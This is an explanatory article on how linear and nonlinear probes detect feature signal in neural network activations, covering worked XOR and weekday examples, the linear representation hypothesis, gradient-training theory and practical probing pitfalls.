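# Linear and nonlinear signal in neural network representations, and whether probes detect it

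## What it means for a signal to be linear or nonlinear

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple fixed function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space.

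To learn how a network arrives at its output, researchers search these activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network may represent, such as whether a sentence mentions a country or whether a film review is favourable. They usually use a probe, a small model that they train to predict the feature from activations while the network stays frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes/no feature, it then compares the sum with a threshold. A nonlinear probe can separate the two answers with a curved boundary. An activation may contain information about a feature in a form that no weighted sum recovers, so a researcher who tries only a linear probe may wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the feature.

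The difference also matters inside the network, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so one of its neurons can respond to a linearly readable feature in a single step. Weighted sums also allow superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

Three metrics are common for evaluating probes. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly drawn input with the feature than to one without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For numerical features, R² is the share of the feature's variance that the predictions account for, calculated as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance.

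### Three small examples

Suppose an activation has two entries, s₁ and s₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature y is their product, so it is +1 when the entries agree and −1 when they differ, a pattern called exclusive or. The four possible activations are the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label. Since y, s₁ and s₂ all have mean zero, the covariance of y with s₁ is E[y·s₁] = E[s₁²·s₂] = E[s₂] = 0. The covariance of y with s₂ is zero for the same reason.

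*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing features from activations, proves that a feature has zero covariance with every entry of the activation exactly when no linear probe beats a constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is convex, as squared error and log loss are, if the penalty on an average prediction never exceeds the average of the penalties. Replacing every prediction within a class with the class's average prediction therefore never raises the loss. Because the probe is linear, that average equals its prediction at the class's mean activation. Zero covariance means that both classes have the same mean activation, so both get the same prediction, and a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

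For the square, the best linear probe under log loss has weights of zero and gives every corner a probability of one half. Any choice of weights gives an AUC of 0.5, because the scores of each class lie symmetrically around the same midpoint. The theorem does not cover accuracy, so a linear probe can still score above chance on that measure. A line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) and labels everything else −1 gets three of the four corners right. Ordinary probe training minimises a convex loss, which does not favour that line, but a search for the most accurate threshold could find it, and the 75% accuracy would look like evidence of linear signal. A probe given the product s₁·s₂ predicts y without error.

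In the second example, the feature is present when a weighted sum of the activation, u = w·h, is close to zero. Here u takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the feature is present when |u| is at most 1, and the other directions of the activation carry no information about the feature. The mean of u is zero whether or not the feature is present, so the theorem applies again. The AUC is also 0.5, since every input with the feature ranks above the inputs at −2 and below those at 2. Squaring u separates the two cases, because u² is at most 1 with the feature and 4 without it.

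This result depends on the symmetry of the distribution. If we add 1 to every value of u, so that the values run from −1 to 3, and still count the feature as present when |u| is at most 1, it is present at −1, 0 and 1 and absent at 2 and 3. A single threshold at 1.5 then separates the two groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a caveat to the theorem: when the distribution is asymmetric, equal means don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5, because AUC depends only on ranking. For example, if u is always 0 with the feature, and without it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, both means are zero, but ranking the inputs by u gives an AUC of 0.75.

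In the third example, the seven days of the week lie in order, equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports a similar arrangement in a middle layer of the language model GPT-2-small. A probe whose weights equal Monday's position gives Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday about 0.62, and the other days less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the rest, and the same construction works for every other day. A probe can also easily separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other.

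Now suppose the days are numbered from Monday as 1, and the label is whether the number is odd or even. A straight line splits the circle into two arcs, but the label changes six times around the circle, so the best line gets only five of the seven days right, against four for always answering "odd". The activation still determines the label completely, because a small network that detects each day with its own threshold and then adds up the detectors for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday makes no errors. Whether these activations count as linear therefore depends on which label the researcher asks about.

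### Four claims about a feature

Papers on neural representations often conflate four claims about a feature. The first is that the feature is a linear function of the network's raw input. The second is that it is linearly decodable, which means that a linear probe can predict it from the activation on unseen data. The third is that it is linearly written, which means that the activation is a sum of terms, one of which is a fixed direction scaled by the feature's strength. The fourth is that it accounts for a large share of the activation's variance.

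To measure the last of these, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) uses linear regression to predict the activation from the feature's value, and takes the R² as the feature's share of the activation's variance. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activation, and its score can be very different from this R².

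Small constructed cases are enough to distinguish the four claims. In the table below, x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. A third independent input, x₃, equals −1 with probability 0.1 and +1 otherwise.

| Activation | Feature | Linear in the input? | AUC of best linear probe | Linearly written? | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₁x₂) | x₂ | yes | 0.5 | no | 0% |
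| (x₁, x₁x₂) | x₁x₂ | no | 1 | yes | 50% |
| (x₁, 0.1·x₂) | x₂ | yes | 1 | yes | 1% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ | yes | 0.75 | yes | 20% |
| x₁ | x₁x₃ | no | 0.9 | no | 64% |

For every pair of the four claims, the table includes a case where one holds and the other doesn't. When the activation is (x₁, x₁x₂), recovering x₂, which was an entry of the input, requires multiplying the activation's two entries, as in the exclusive-or example. The product x₁x₂ was a nonlinear function of the input and is now an entry of the activation. Shrinking x₂ to a tenth of its size removes nearly all its variance but leaves it perfectly readable.

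A network can write a feature linearly without making it fully readable by a linear probe. For example, if the activation is the single number x₁ + 2x₂ and each input is −1 or +1, the sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Each value identifies both inputs, but x₁ alternates between −1 and +1 as the sum increases, so no single threshold recovers it. In the remaining case, the probe scores well on a feature that the layer did not write. The activation contains only x₁, but the feature x₁x₃ equals x₁ nine times out of ten, so the probe can usually predict it from x₁. Flipping x₃ changes the feature but not the activation.

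If a yes/no feature explains any of the variance in Lampinen and colleagues' sense, its two classes have different mean activations. By the theorem in *LEACE*, some linear probe then beats a constant guess, though the improvement may be very small. A linear probe that beats a constant guess does not imply that the feature explains a large share of the variance.

Trained networks show the same separation. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on vectors of 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. The second feature is nonlinear in the input. The networks reported both features perfectly on held-out data, and because they did so with a linear classification of the last hidden layer, both were linearly decodable there. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up analysis of these networks, found that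 the first feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the second for around 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters defined by the first feature, with almost no trace of the second. A method that ranks signals by variance would therefore miss the second feature.

In the same experiments, a linear probe recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, because random weighted sums of the input had preserved it. High probe accuracy therefore does not establish that training put the feature there.

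A feature's writing and reading directions can differ even when both writing and reading are linear. Suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1). Probe weights of (1, −1) respond to cats and ignore happiness, while weights of (0, 1) do the reverse. The cat probe therefore points in a different direction from the one that text about cats adds. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a feature's two directions can be almost perpendicular, though they must line up if both vectors have length one and the readings are nearly exact. A probe's weights must be close to perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features. With at most k features active at once, the number of dimensions needed for linearly written features grows roughly as k² if reading must also be linear, and roughly as k if it can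 be nonlinear.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives the same distinction from a change of units. Multiplying the first entry of every activation by ten changes a writing direction of (1, 1) to (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must change to (0.1, 1) to return the same score. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to mistake a probe's weights for the direction that the network writes. The practical risk is greatest when a researcher trains a probe and then adds its weights to an activation to change the network's behaviour.

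### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis extends such claims from single features to networks in general. Its modern wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

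*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), by Lewis Smith, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the sentence. The weak reading is that networks represent as directions "some or many" of the features they use, and the strong reading is that they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" those features this way. Smith, then on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered the weak reading well supported and the strong one much more speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

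Whether a circle of weekdays refutes the strong form depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah concedes that the definition in *Toy Models* combined two ideas. The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The second is that features are mathematically linear, so two features together are represented by the sum of their separate vectors, and a stronger feature by a longer vector. Olah considers the second idea deeper. A circle violates the first idea but can satisfy the second, since one can add a two-dimensional vector to an activation as easily as a one-dimensional one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) complicates this by showing that circles can arise when a network compresses features that were originally one-dimensional. It also finds no consensus on how to state the hypothesis.

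The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that the feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only when it names a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. In their formalization, a feature is linearly represented at that layer if there are weights W and a constant b for which the loss of the prediction W·h + b, averaged over the dataset, is no larger than a stated tolerance ε. If the loss counts errors, this average is one minus the accuracy. They treat whether the network uses the representation as a further claim, which has to be tested by editing the activation and checking that the output changes accordingly.

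Each of the four items can change whether a signal counts as linear. In the second example, shifting u by 1 changed only the dataset. To illustrate the choice of feature, Lee and colleagues cite a network that Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. The colour of a piece follows from its owner and whose turn it is, again in an exclusive-or pattern, and a linear probe for colour fails on activations that represent ownership linearly.

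Whether a signal counts as linear under this definition still depends on the tolerance ε. If the loss is the error rate and ε is 0.25, the exclusive or from the first example counts as linearly represented, because a line can classify three of the four corners correctly. A feature present in 5% of inputs qualifies at ε = 0.05 even with all weights at zero, because always answering "absent" is wrong only 5% of the time. A useful tolerance therefore has to be well below the loss of the best constant guess, and AUC or log loss is safer than accuracy for the comparison.

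### A definition of nonlinear signal

Nonlinear signal is what remains predictable from the activation once the best linear predictor has been used. For a numerical feature y and squared error, the definition has an exact form. Let L(h) be the best linear prediction of y from the activation h, and let F(h) be the best prediction by any rule whatever, which is the average of y among inputs with that activation. The variance of y then splits into three parts:

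Var(y) = Var(L(h)) + Var(F(h) − L(h)) + E[(y − F(h))²]

The parts add up without cross terms because the errors of the best linear prediction are uncorrelated with every linear function of the activation, and the errors of F are uncorrelated with every function of it. The first part divided by Var(y) is the R² of the best linear predictor. The second part is the nonlinear signal, and the third is variation that no probe can predict from this layer.

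For the exclusive or, the linear, nonlinear and missing shares are 0, 1 and 0. For x₁ in the activation x₁ + 2x₂ they are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and for odd against even weekdays they are about 0.05, 0.95 and 0. The feature x₁x₃, read from an activation that contains only x₁, has shares of 0.64, 0 and 0.36. Any probe, linear or not, makes errors there because the activation lacks information about x₃. The definition also distinguishes nonlinear signal from a nonlinear dependence on the input. The odd-or-even sum that Lampinen and colleagues' networks computed is a nonlinear function of the input, but a linear classifier reads it without error from the last hidden layer, so its nonlinear share there is 0.

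For a yes/no feature, the amount of nonlinear signal measured depends on the score. Monday on the circle of weekdays has a linear R² of only one third, since a weighted sum cannot equal 1 on Monday and 0 on all six other days. Under squared error, the remaining two thirds counts as nonlinear signal. But a threshold on the same weighted sum identifies Monday every time, so there is no nonlinear signal under accuracy or AUC. The relevant comparison for a yes/no feature is between the best linear probe, including its threshold, and the best nonlinear probe under the same score.

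## How gradient training produces linear and nonlinear components

A network starts with random weights, which training adjusts by gradient descent. Each step calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates these changes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Researchers have measured, and in simple cases proved, which functions networks trained this way learn first and what form those functions take in the hidden layers. A tester therefore has some idea of what to expect before training a probe.

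Much of this research uses "linear" to mean linear in the network's raw input. Such results do not show whether a linear probe can read a function from a hidden layer.

### Linear functions come first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier of the raw input accounts for. Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two classifiers with the same accuracy may be right about different inputs. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is the further reduction that F offers to someone who already knows L. The measure is the difference between them:

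μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

If μ equals I(F;Y), the network's answer adds nothing to the linear classifier's.

In one task, the network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, as belonging to the first five classes or the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier L, μ was 80% of I(F;Y). Nakkiran and colleagues then replaced L with a classifier that was equally informative about the label but made its errors at random, and the share fell to 31%. Early in training, the network therefore agreed with the linear classifier much more than their accuracy alone would explain. The 80% figure is favourable, however, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers picked the one that best fitted the network at that point.

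As training continued, μ levelled off near I(L;Y), the linear classifier's information about the label. It stayed there even after the network had fitted every training example, so the network kept the linear part and added to it. These measurements cover only the network's answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that its decision boundary may be very complex even while a linear classifier agrees with most of those answers.

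Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, describe the same progression in terms of the statistics of the data. They trained an 18-layer image network on synthetic images that matched only the mean and covariance of each CIFAR-10 class. For about the first 50 training steps, this network classified real CIFAR-10 images as accurately as a network trained on them. Networks trained on synthetic images from two generative models, which also reproduce finer statistics, matched the network trained on real images for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

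This result slightly weakens the claim that learning starts out purely linear. *LEACE* proves that a linear classifier can distinguish classes if and only if their means differ. A quadratic classifier can also distinguish classes that differ only in their covariances. The synthetic images in the 50-step comparison contained both kinds of difference.

### What one gradient step adds

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, worked out exactly what a single step does to a hidden layer in a simple setting. The input x has d independent entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The target is y = g(β*·x) plus noise, where β* is an unknown direction and g is a fixed curve. The curve splits into uncorrelated parts:

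g(z) = g₁·z + g₂·(z² − 1) + higher-degree parts

The network has N hidden neurons. Neuron i computes σ(wᵢ·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons, with weights proportional to a₁, …, a_N. At the start, each wᵢ is a random vector of length one and each aᵢ is a random number of typical size 1/√N. Training takes one gradient step of size η on the wᵢ, using n examples. It then fits the output weights on n fresh examples by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The results hold in the limit where n, d and N grow in fixed proportion.

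Without the gradient step, the network could learn only the linear part of the target. The neurons are nonlinear, but in this limit the nonlinear part of their random responses behaves like noise and doesn't help ridge regression fit the target.

The step moves wᵢ by η times the average, over the examples, of aᵢ·y·σ′(wᵢ·x)·x, where σ′ is the slope of σ. (The full gradient has another term, which is negligible here.) The slope varies from example to example, but its mean c₁ is the same for every neuron. Replacing the slope with its mean leaves c₁·aᵢ·β, where β is the average of y·x over the n examples. Every neuron therefore moves along β by an amount proportional to its own aᵢ, so the matrix of these updates has rank one. Moniri and colleagues build on an earlier proof that the rest of the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

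The vector β is an estimate of the covariance between the label and the input. Its expected value is g₁·β*, so it carries information about the right direction only if the target has a linear part. In the limit, the cosine between β and β* is

|g₁| / √(g₁² + (d/n)·(V + s²))

where V is the variance of g(β*·x) and s² is the variance of the noise. In one of their simulations, g₁ and g₂ were both 1, which makes V equal to 3, with s² = 0.5, d = 300 and n = 1,000. The formula then gives a cosine of about 0.70.

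After the step, neuron i computes σ(wᵢ·x + η·c₁·aᵢ·(β·x)), with wᵢ still standing for its initial weights. Expanding σ in powers of the added term gives the new activation:

h(x) ≈ h₀(x) + Σₖ cₖ·(c₁η)ᵏ·(β·x)ᵏ·a⁽ᵏ⁾

Here h₀ is the activation before the step, cₖ is a constant that depends on σ, and a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list (a₁ᵏ, …, a_Nᵏ). If a term is large enough, it appears as a spike in the matrix of activations for all n examples. A spike is a singular value distinctly larger than the rest, so the activations are stretched unusually far along one direction.

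Whether the k-th term is large enough depends on the step size η. Its singular value is of order √n·ηᵏ·N^((1−k)/2), because each of the N entries of a⁽ᵏ⁾ is about N^(−k/2). The largest singular value of the untrained activations is of order √n. With a constant η, the k = 1 term is of the same order as the untrained part, while the k = 2 term is smaller by a factor of about √n and disappears in the limit. A constant step therefore adds a single spike, which carries only β·x, and the network still learns only the linear part of the target.

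Now let the step size grow as η = n^α. Since N is proportional to n, the k-th term exceeds the untrained part by a factor of order n^(kα − (k−1)/2), which grows with n whenever α is greater than (k−1)/(2k). The thresholds for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. So if

(ℓ−1)/(2ℓ) < α < ℓ/(2ℓ+2)

there are exactly ℓ spikes. Moniri and colleagues also prove that the top ℓ singular vectors, which give each example's position along the stretched directions, span the same space as the powers 1 to ℓ of β·x.

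If α = 0.29, which lies between 1/4 and 1/3, then ℓ = 2. The exponents for the first three terms are 0.29, 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08 and 0.87 − 1 = −0.13, so the linear and quadratic terms grow relative to the untrained part and the cubic term fades. The simulation with 1,000 examples used this step size and showed two isolated singular values, one aligned with β·x and the other with its square. The quadratic spike is weaker than the linear one by a factor of order n^0.21, or about 4 for n = 1,000 if we ignore the constants.

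The second spike helps the network fit the curve. In another simulation, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets: a linear one with added noise, and one with a quadratic part of the same variance in place of the noise. The errors for the two targets fell together for α below 1/4 and separated between 1/4 and 1/3, as the network began to learn the quadratic part. In this setting, the network learns the quadratic part only because it has already picked up the direction β* from the linear part. If the target has no linear part, β contains no information about β*, and the step gives no improvement in the limit.

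"Linear" in this theorem means linear in the input. The quadratic spike carries (β·x)², which is nonlinear in the input, but it enters the hidden layer as the fixed direction a⁽²⁾ scaled by the value of (β·x)², so the feature is linearly written there. The ridge regression that learns this feature is also a linear readout, so detecting (β·x)² in this hidden layer does not require a nonlinear probe.

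Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, analysed the case α = 1/2 with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, supported by simulations. They found that no finite number of spikes describes the hidden layer, and that the network can fit an arbitrary curve along the one direction it has learned but only linear functions in all directions perpendicular to it.

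### How linear directions form during longer training

One step on a target with a single relevant direction gives no information about how several features share a layer. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the course of training for two yes/no features, which they call shape and colour. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The mean activation for each of the four combinations is then, apart from a constant,

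s·u + c·v + s·c·w

where u, v and w are vectors, which the theory takes to be perpendicular. The last term is the exclusive or of shape and colour. If w is zero, changing the shape moves the activation by the same vector for red and for blue objects. Otherwise the shift is 2(u + w) for red and 2(u − w) for blue.

Yang and colleagues measure linearity by the cosine between these two shifts, which is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |w|²/|u|². The cosine is 1 if the exclusive-or term is absent, 0 if it is as strong as the shape term, and negative if it is stronger.

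The cosine predicts how well a probe transfers. A difference-of-means probe trained only on red objects has weights proportional to u + w. On blue objects, its score changes with shape in proportion to |u|² − |w|², so it does worse as ν rises and gets the shapes backwards if ν exceeds 1. A probe trained on both colours can use u alone and detects shape equally well for either colour. A linear probe can therefore score highly despite a low cosine when the training and test data contain the same mixture of contexts.

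To obtain exact solutions, Yang and colleagues start with a network that has no nonlinearities and whose readout is always optimal for the current hidden layer. The strength λ of each term, such as |u|² or |w|², then grows separately. At first it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to p, the product of the term's strength in the input and its strength in the target. Once λ is large, its growth slows to a rate proportional to p/λ, so λ ends up proportional to √p. If νₓ and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and the targets, the hidden layer therefore approaches

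ν = √(νₓ·ν_y)

If the inputs have νₓ = 1 (a cosine of 0) and the targets have ν_y = 0.25 (a cosine of 0.6), the hidden layer ends at ν = 0.5 (a cosine of one third). In deeper networks the targets have more influence, and with six hidden layers the last one ends at a cosine of about 0.53. When the targets contain no exclusive-or term, as with separate yes/no labels for shape and colour, the cosine ends at 1. Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction, the usual training task for language models, gives noisier targets for which ν_y may not be negligible.

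The cosine can also exceed its final value during training. When the initial weights are small and p is larger for shape than for the exclusive or, the shape term grows first and the cosine comes close to 1. The exclusive-or term catches up later. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this takes, so a network whose training stops partway may look more linear than it would after further training. In small convolutional networks trained on synthetic images of shapes, larger initial weights lowered the maximum cosine, as the theory predicts, and deeper networks had a higher final cosine.

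Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide layers, either of two common types of nonlinearity reduces the cosine, multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1. They tested the prediction on the final layer of Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, using 18 pairs of languages and 80 word pairs for each, such as "man" and "hombre". Replacing the nonlinear function in the preceding block with the identity raised the cosine for all 18 language pairs. Linear probes generalized at least as well for 17 of them, with an average gain in accuracy of about one percentage point. Taking activations from before rather than after a nonlinearity can therefore change a linear probe's result, though the effect in this test was small.

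When these networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the arrangement of the input matters more than that of the labels. Clean targets guarantee a cosine of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1, and only under further symmetry assumptions. For larger νₓ, the cosine is below 1, and it approaches −1 as the exclusive-or term comes to dominate the inputs.

### Arguments that linear structure is unavoidable

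Some researchers go further and argue that a successful network must represent its features linearly. The simplest argument is that most networks end with a linear layer, so any feature that a network outputs correctly through that layer is linearly decodable from the last hidden layer. This argument applies only to features in the output, and only to the last hidden layer.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that linear representations in language models result from next-token prediction together with the kind of solution that gradient descent favours. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested whether a linear output layer also matters. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations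 reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. Gradient descent alone therefore did not guarantee that a linear probe could read the answer.

Another argument for linear structure comes from compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar features. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers k yes/no features and linear readouts that gradient descent trains on some of the 2ᵏ combinations. Each readout must be correct on all combinations, including those absent from its training data, and readouts trained on different permissible sets of combinations must give identical probabilities for every input. The paper proves that under these conditions each activation is a sum of one vector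 per feature, and that changes in different features move the activation in perpendicular directions.

The proof assumes a linear readout, so it cannot explain why a network would need one. It also requires identical probabilities, a strict condition that Uselis and colleagues acknowledge may hold only approximately. They examined pretrained image models on datasets that contain every combination of attributes such as shape, size and colour. Even after they discarded the directions that linear probes did not use, sums of one vector per feature explained only 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for random baselines. Models in which these sums explained more of the variance generalized better to unseen combinations. The evidence therefore suggests that networks tend towards linear structure but do not need it.

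Saurez and colleagues base their own argument on the layers inside a transformer. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, applies a linear map to the activations it copies, and the final layer is also linear. They prove that a feature can pass through these linear maps only if the relevant information lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. But their definition of passing through requires that a linear readout can recover the feature. The theorem therefore covers only features that are already linearly decodable and does not establish whether the network uses others.

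It can use others, because the next layer does not stop at its linear map. For the earlier exclusive-or example, where the activation's entries s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1, a layer with two ReLU neurons can compute

max(0, s₁ + s₂) + max(0, −s₁ − s₂) − 1

The result is 1 if the two entries agree and −1 if they differ. Both neurons compute a weighted sum and then apply the nonlinearity that makes this result possible. A layer can turn an activation's distance from the origin into a linear signal in a similar way. An attention head whose linear map preserves both entries also preserves their exclusive or, which a later layer can decode.

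One neuron can respond directly to a linear code, while a curved code needs several. This may well make linear codes more common in hidden layers, but networks can also learn nonlinear ones. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* describes small networks that were trained to repeat a sequence and learned to store the item at each position by the scale of a vector instead of its direction.

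### Why a hard feature takes up little variance

Two features that can be decoded equally well from a network may still account for different amounts of the variance in its activations. In networks trained by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature (the value of one input) explained roughly ten times as much of the last hidden layer's variance as the hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). Their experiments suggest two causes.

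The first is the order in which the networks learned the features. They learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after they had learned it, and grew fastest while they were learning the hard feature. To reverse the order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still had more.

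The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, one network might compute the exclusive or of two inputs X and Y, each 0 or 1, by adding the outputs of a neuron for "X but not Y" and a neuron for "Y but not X". Another might subtract the output of a neuron for "X and Y" from the output of a neuron for "X or Y".

| X | Y | Exclusive or | X but not Y | Y but not X | X or Y | X and Y |
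|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe can recover the exclusive or perfectly from either pair of neurons. But the first pair has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each pair loses information that the other keeps, so no function, linear or not, converts one into the other. The natural codes for a linear feature, however, are all linear transformations of each other.

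The extra distinctions also add variance that the label does not explain. If all four input patterns are equally common, the exclusive or explains one third of the variance of either pair. In the first pair, the rest comes from the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0). With four binary inputs and a separate neuron for each of the eight patterns with an odd sum, the label explains one fifteenth of the variance of those neurons, about 7%, even though their sum gives the label exactly.

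Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation by regressing the activations on all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs instead of on the odd-or-even label alone. Any function of the four inputs is linear in these patterns, so the regression captures every way of computing the feature from them. A large gap remained when the networks had learned both features together, but it disappeared when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns then explained slightly more variance than the easy feature did. The two causes together explain most of the gap, though neither accounts for it alone.

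Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels and finds the directions along which activations vary most, easily loses the hard feature. In one network, keeping only the top two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Each additional easy feature a network had to learn pushed the hard one further down the ranking of components.

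Representational similarity analysis, which is common in neuroscience, has the same weakness. It measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs and checks whether two networks produce similar patterns of distances. A feature's average contribution to the squared distance is proportional to its variance, so the easy feature dominates the comparison. Lampinen and colleagues show in their follow-up that a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Two networks trained on the same hard features can even look less similar to each other than to a network trained on easy ones.

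A linear probe can still detect the hard feature because it is trained with labels. It can put a large weight on a direction with little variance, and its score depends on how cleanly the two classes separate along that direction. A strong penalty on large weights can make the probe less able to use such directions.

The network still used the hard feature, even though that feature accounted for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations with and without a feature and added multiples of that difference to each activation. This changed the network's answer for that feature on every input and left its answers for the other feature unchanged unless the edit was extremely large. Changing the answer took a smaller edit for the hard feature than for the easy one.

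Variance matters when a probe's label could reflect either feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the two features were highly predictive, both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A high probe score may therefore reflect an easier property that correlates with the label, even when the intended feature is equally readable.

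A feature's variance also depends on how common the feature is and when the network has to report it. Features present in 10% of the training examples had less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, and in transformers, features that had to be reported earlier in the output had more variance. The bias towards easy features generally persisted under weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. But with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, networks trained with some optimizers ended up with a slight bias towards hard features. In networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, an object's shape had more variance than its colour when the networks classified images of single objects, even though they had learned colour first.

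## Running a linear probe and interpreting its score

A linear probe is quick to fit. Most of the effort goes into choosing the label and the data and interpreting the score.

### The procedure

The researcher first defines the label precisely enough that two people would label the same inputs alike. For "mentions a country", they must decide whether "French cooking" counts. For a numerical feature, they must also choose the scale. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, predicted the hue of cartoon faces from an image model's activations, with hue as a number from 0 to 1. Hue is circular, so 0 and 1 are the same colour, and the predictions were inaccurate near both ends. In other tests they replaced each cyclic quantity with its sine and cosine, which don't jump where the cycle restarts.

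The researcher next chooses a token position and a layer. A language model produces an activation at every layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models process text from left to right, so a probe at the third word of a sentence can't detect a country named in the tenth. Attention also has to bring information from earlier tokens to the chosen position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the Othello network mentioned earlier. Their probe for whether a square was empty was 76.8% accurate just before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% accurate just after them. Researchers should therefore fit a separate probe at every layer. A researcher who reports only the best layer should choose it using validation data, not the test set.

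Near-duplicates must be kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the probe can score well on test inputs just because they closely resemble training inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues rendered each cartoon scene in two visual styles and put both versions on the same side. Small balanced datasets cause a subtler problem, which came up in the discussion of a post by Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks had split about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities 80/20 into training and test data, and some of the probes for whether a statement was true scored well below 50%. If most of the training statements about India happen to be true, balance means that most of the test statements about India must be false, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth does worse than chance on them.

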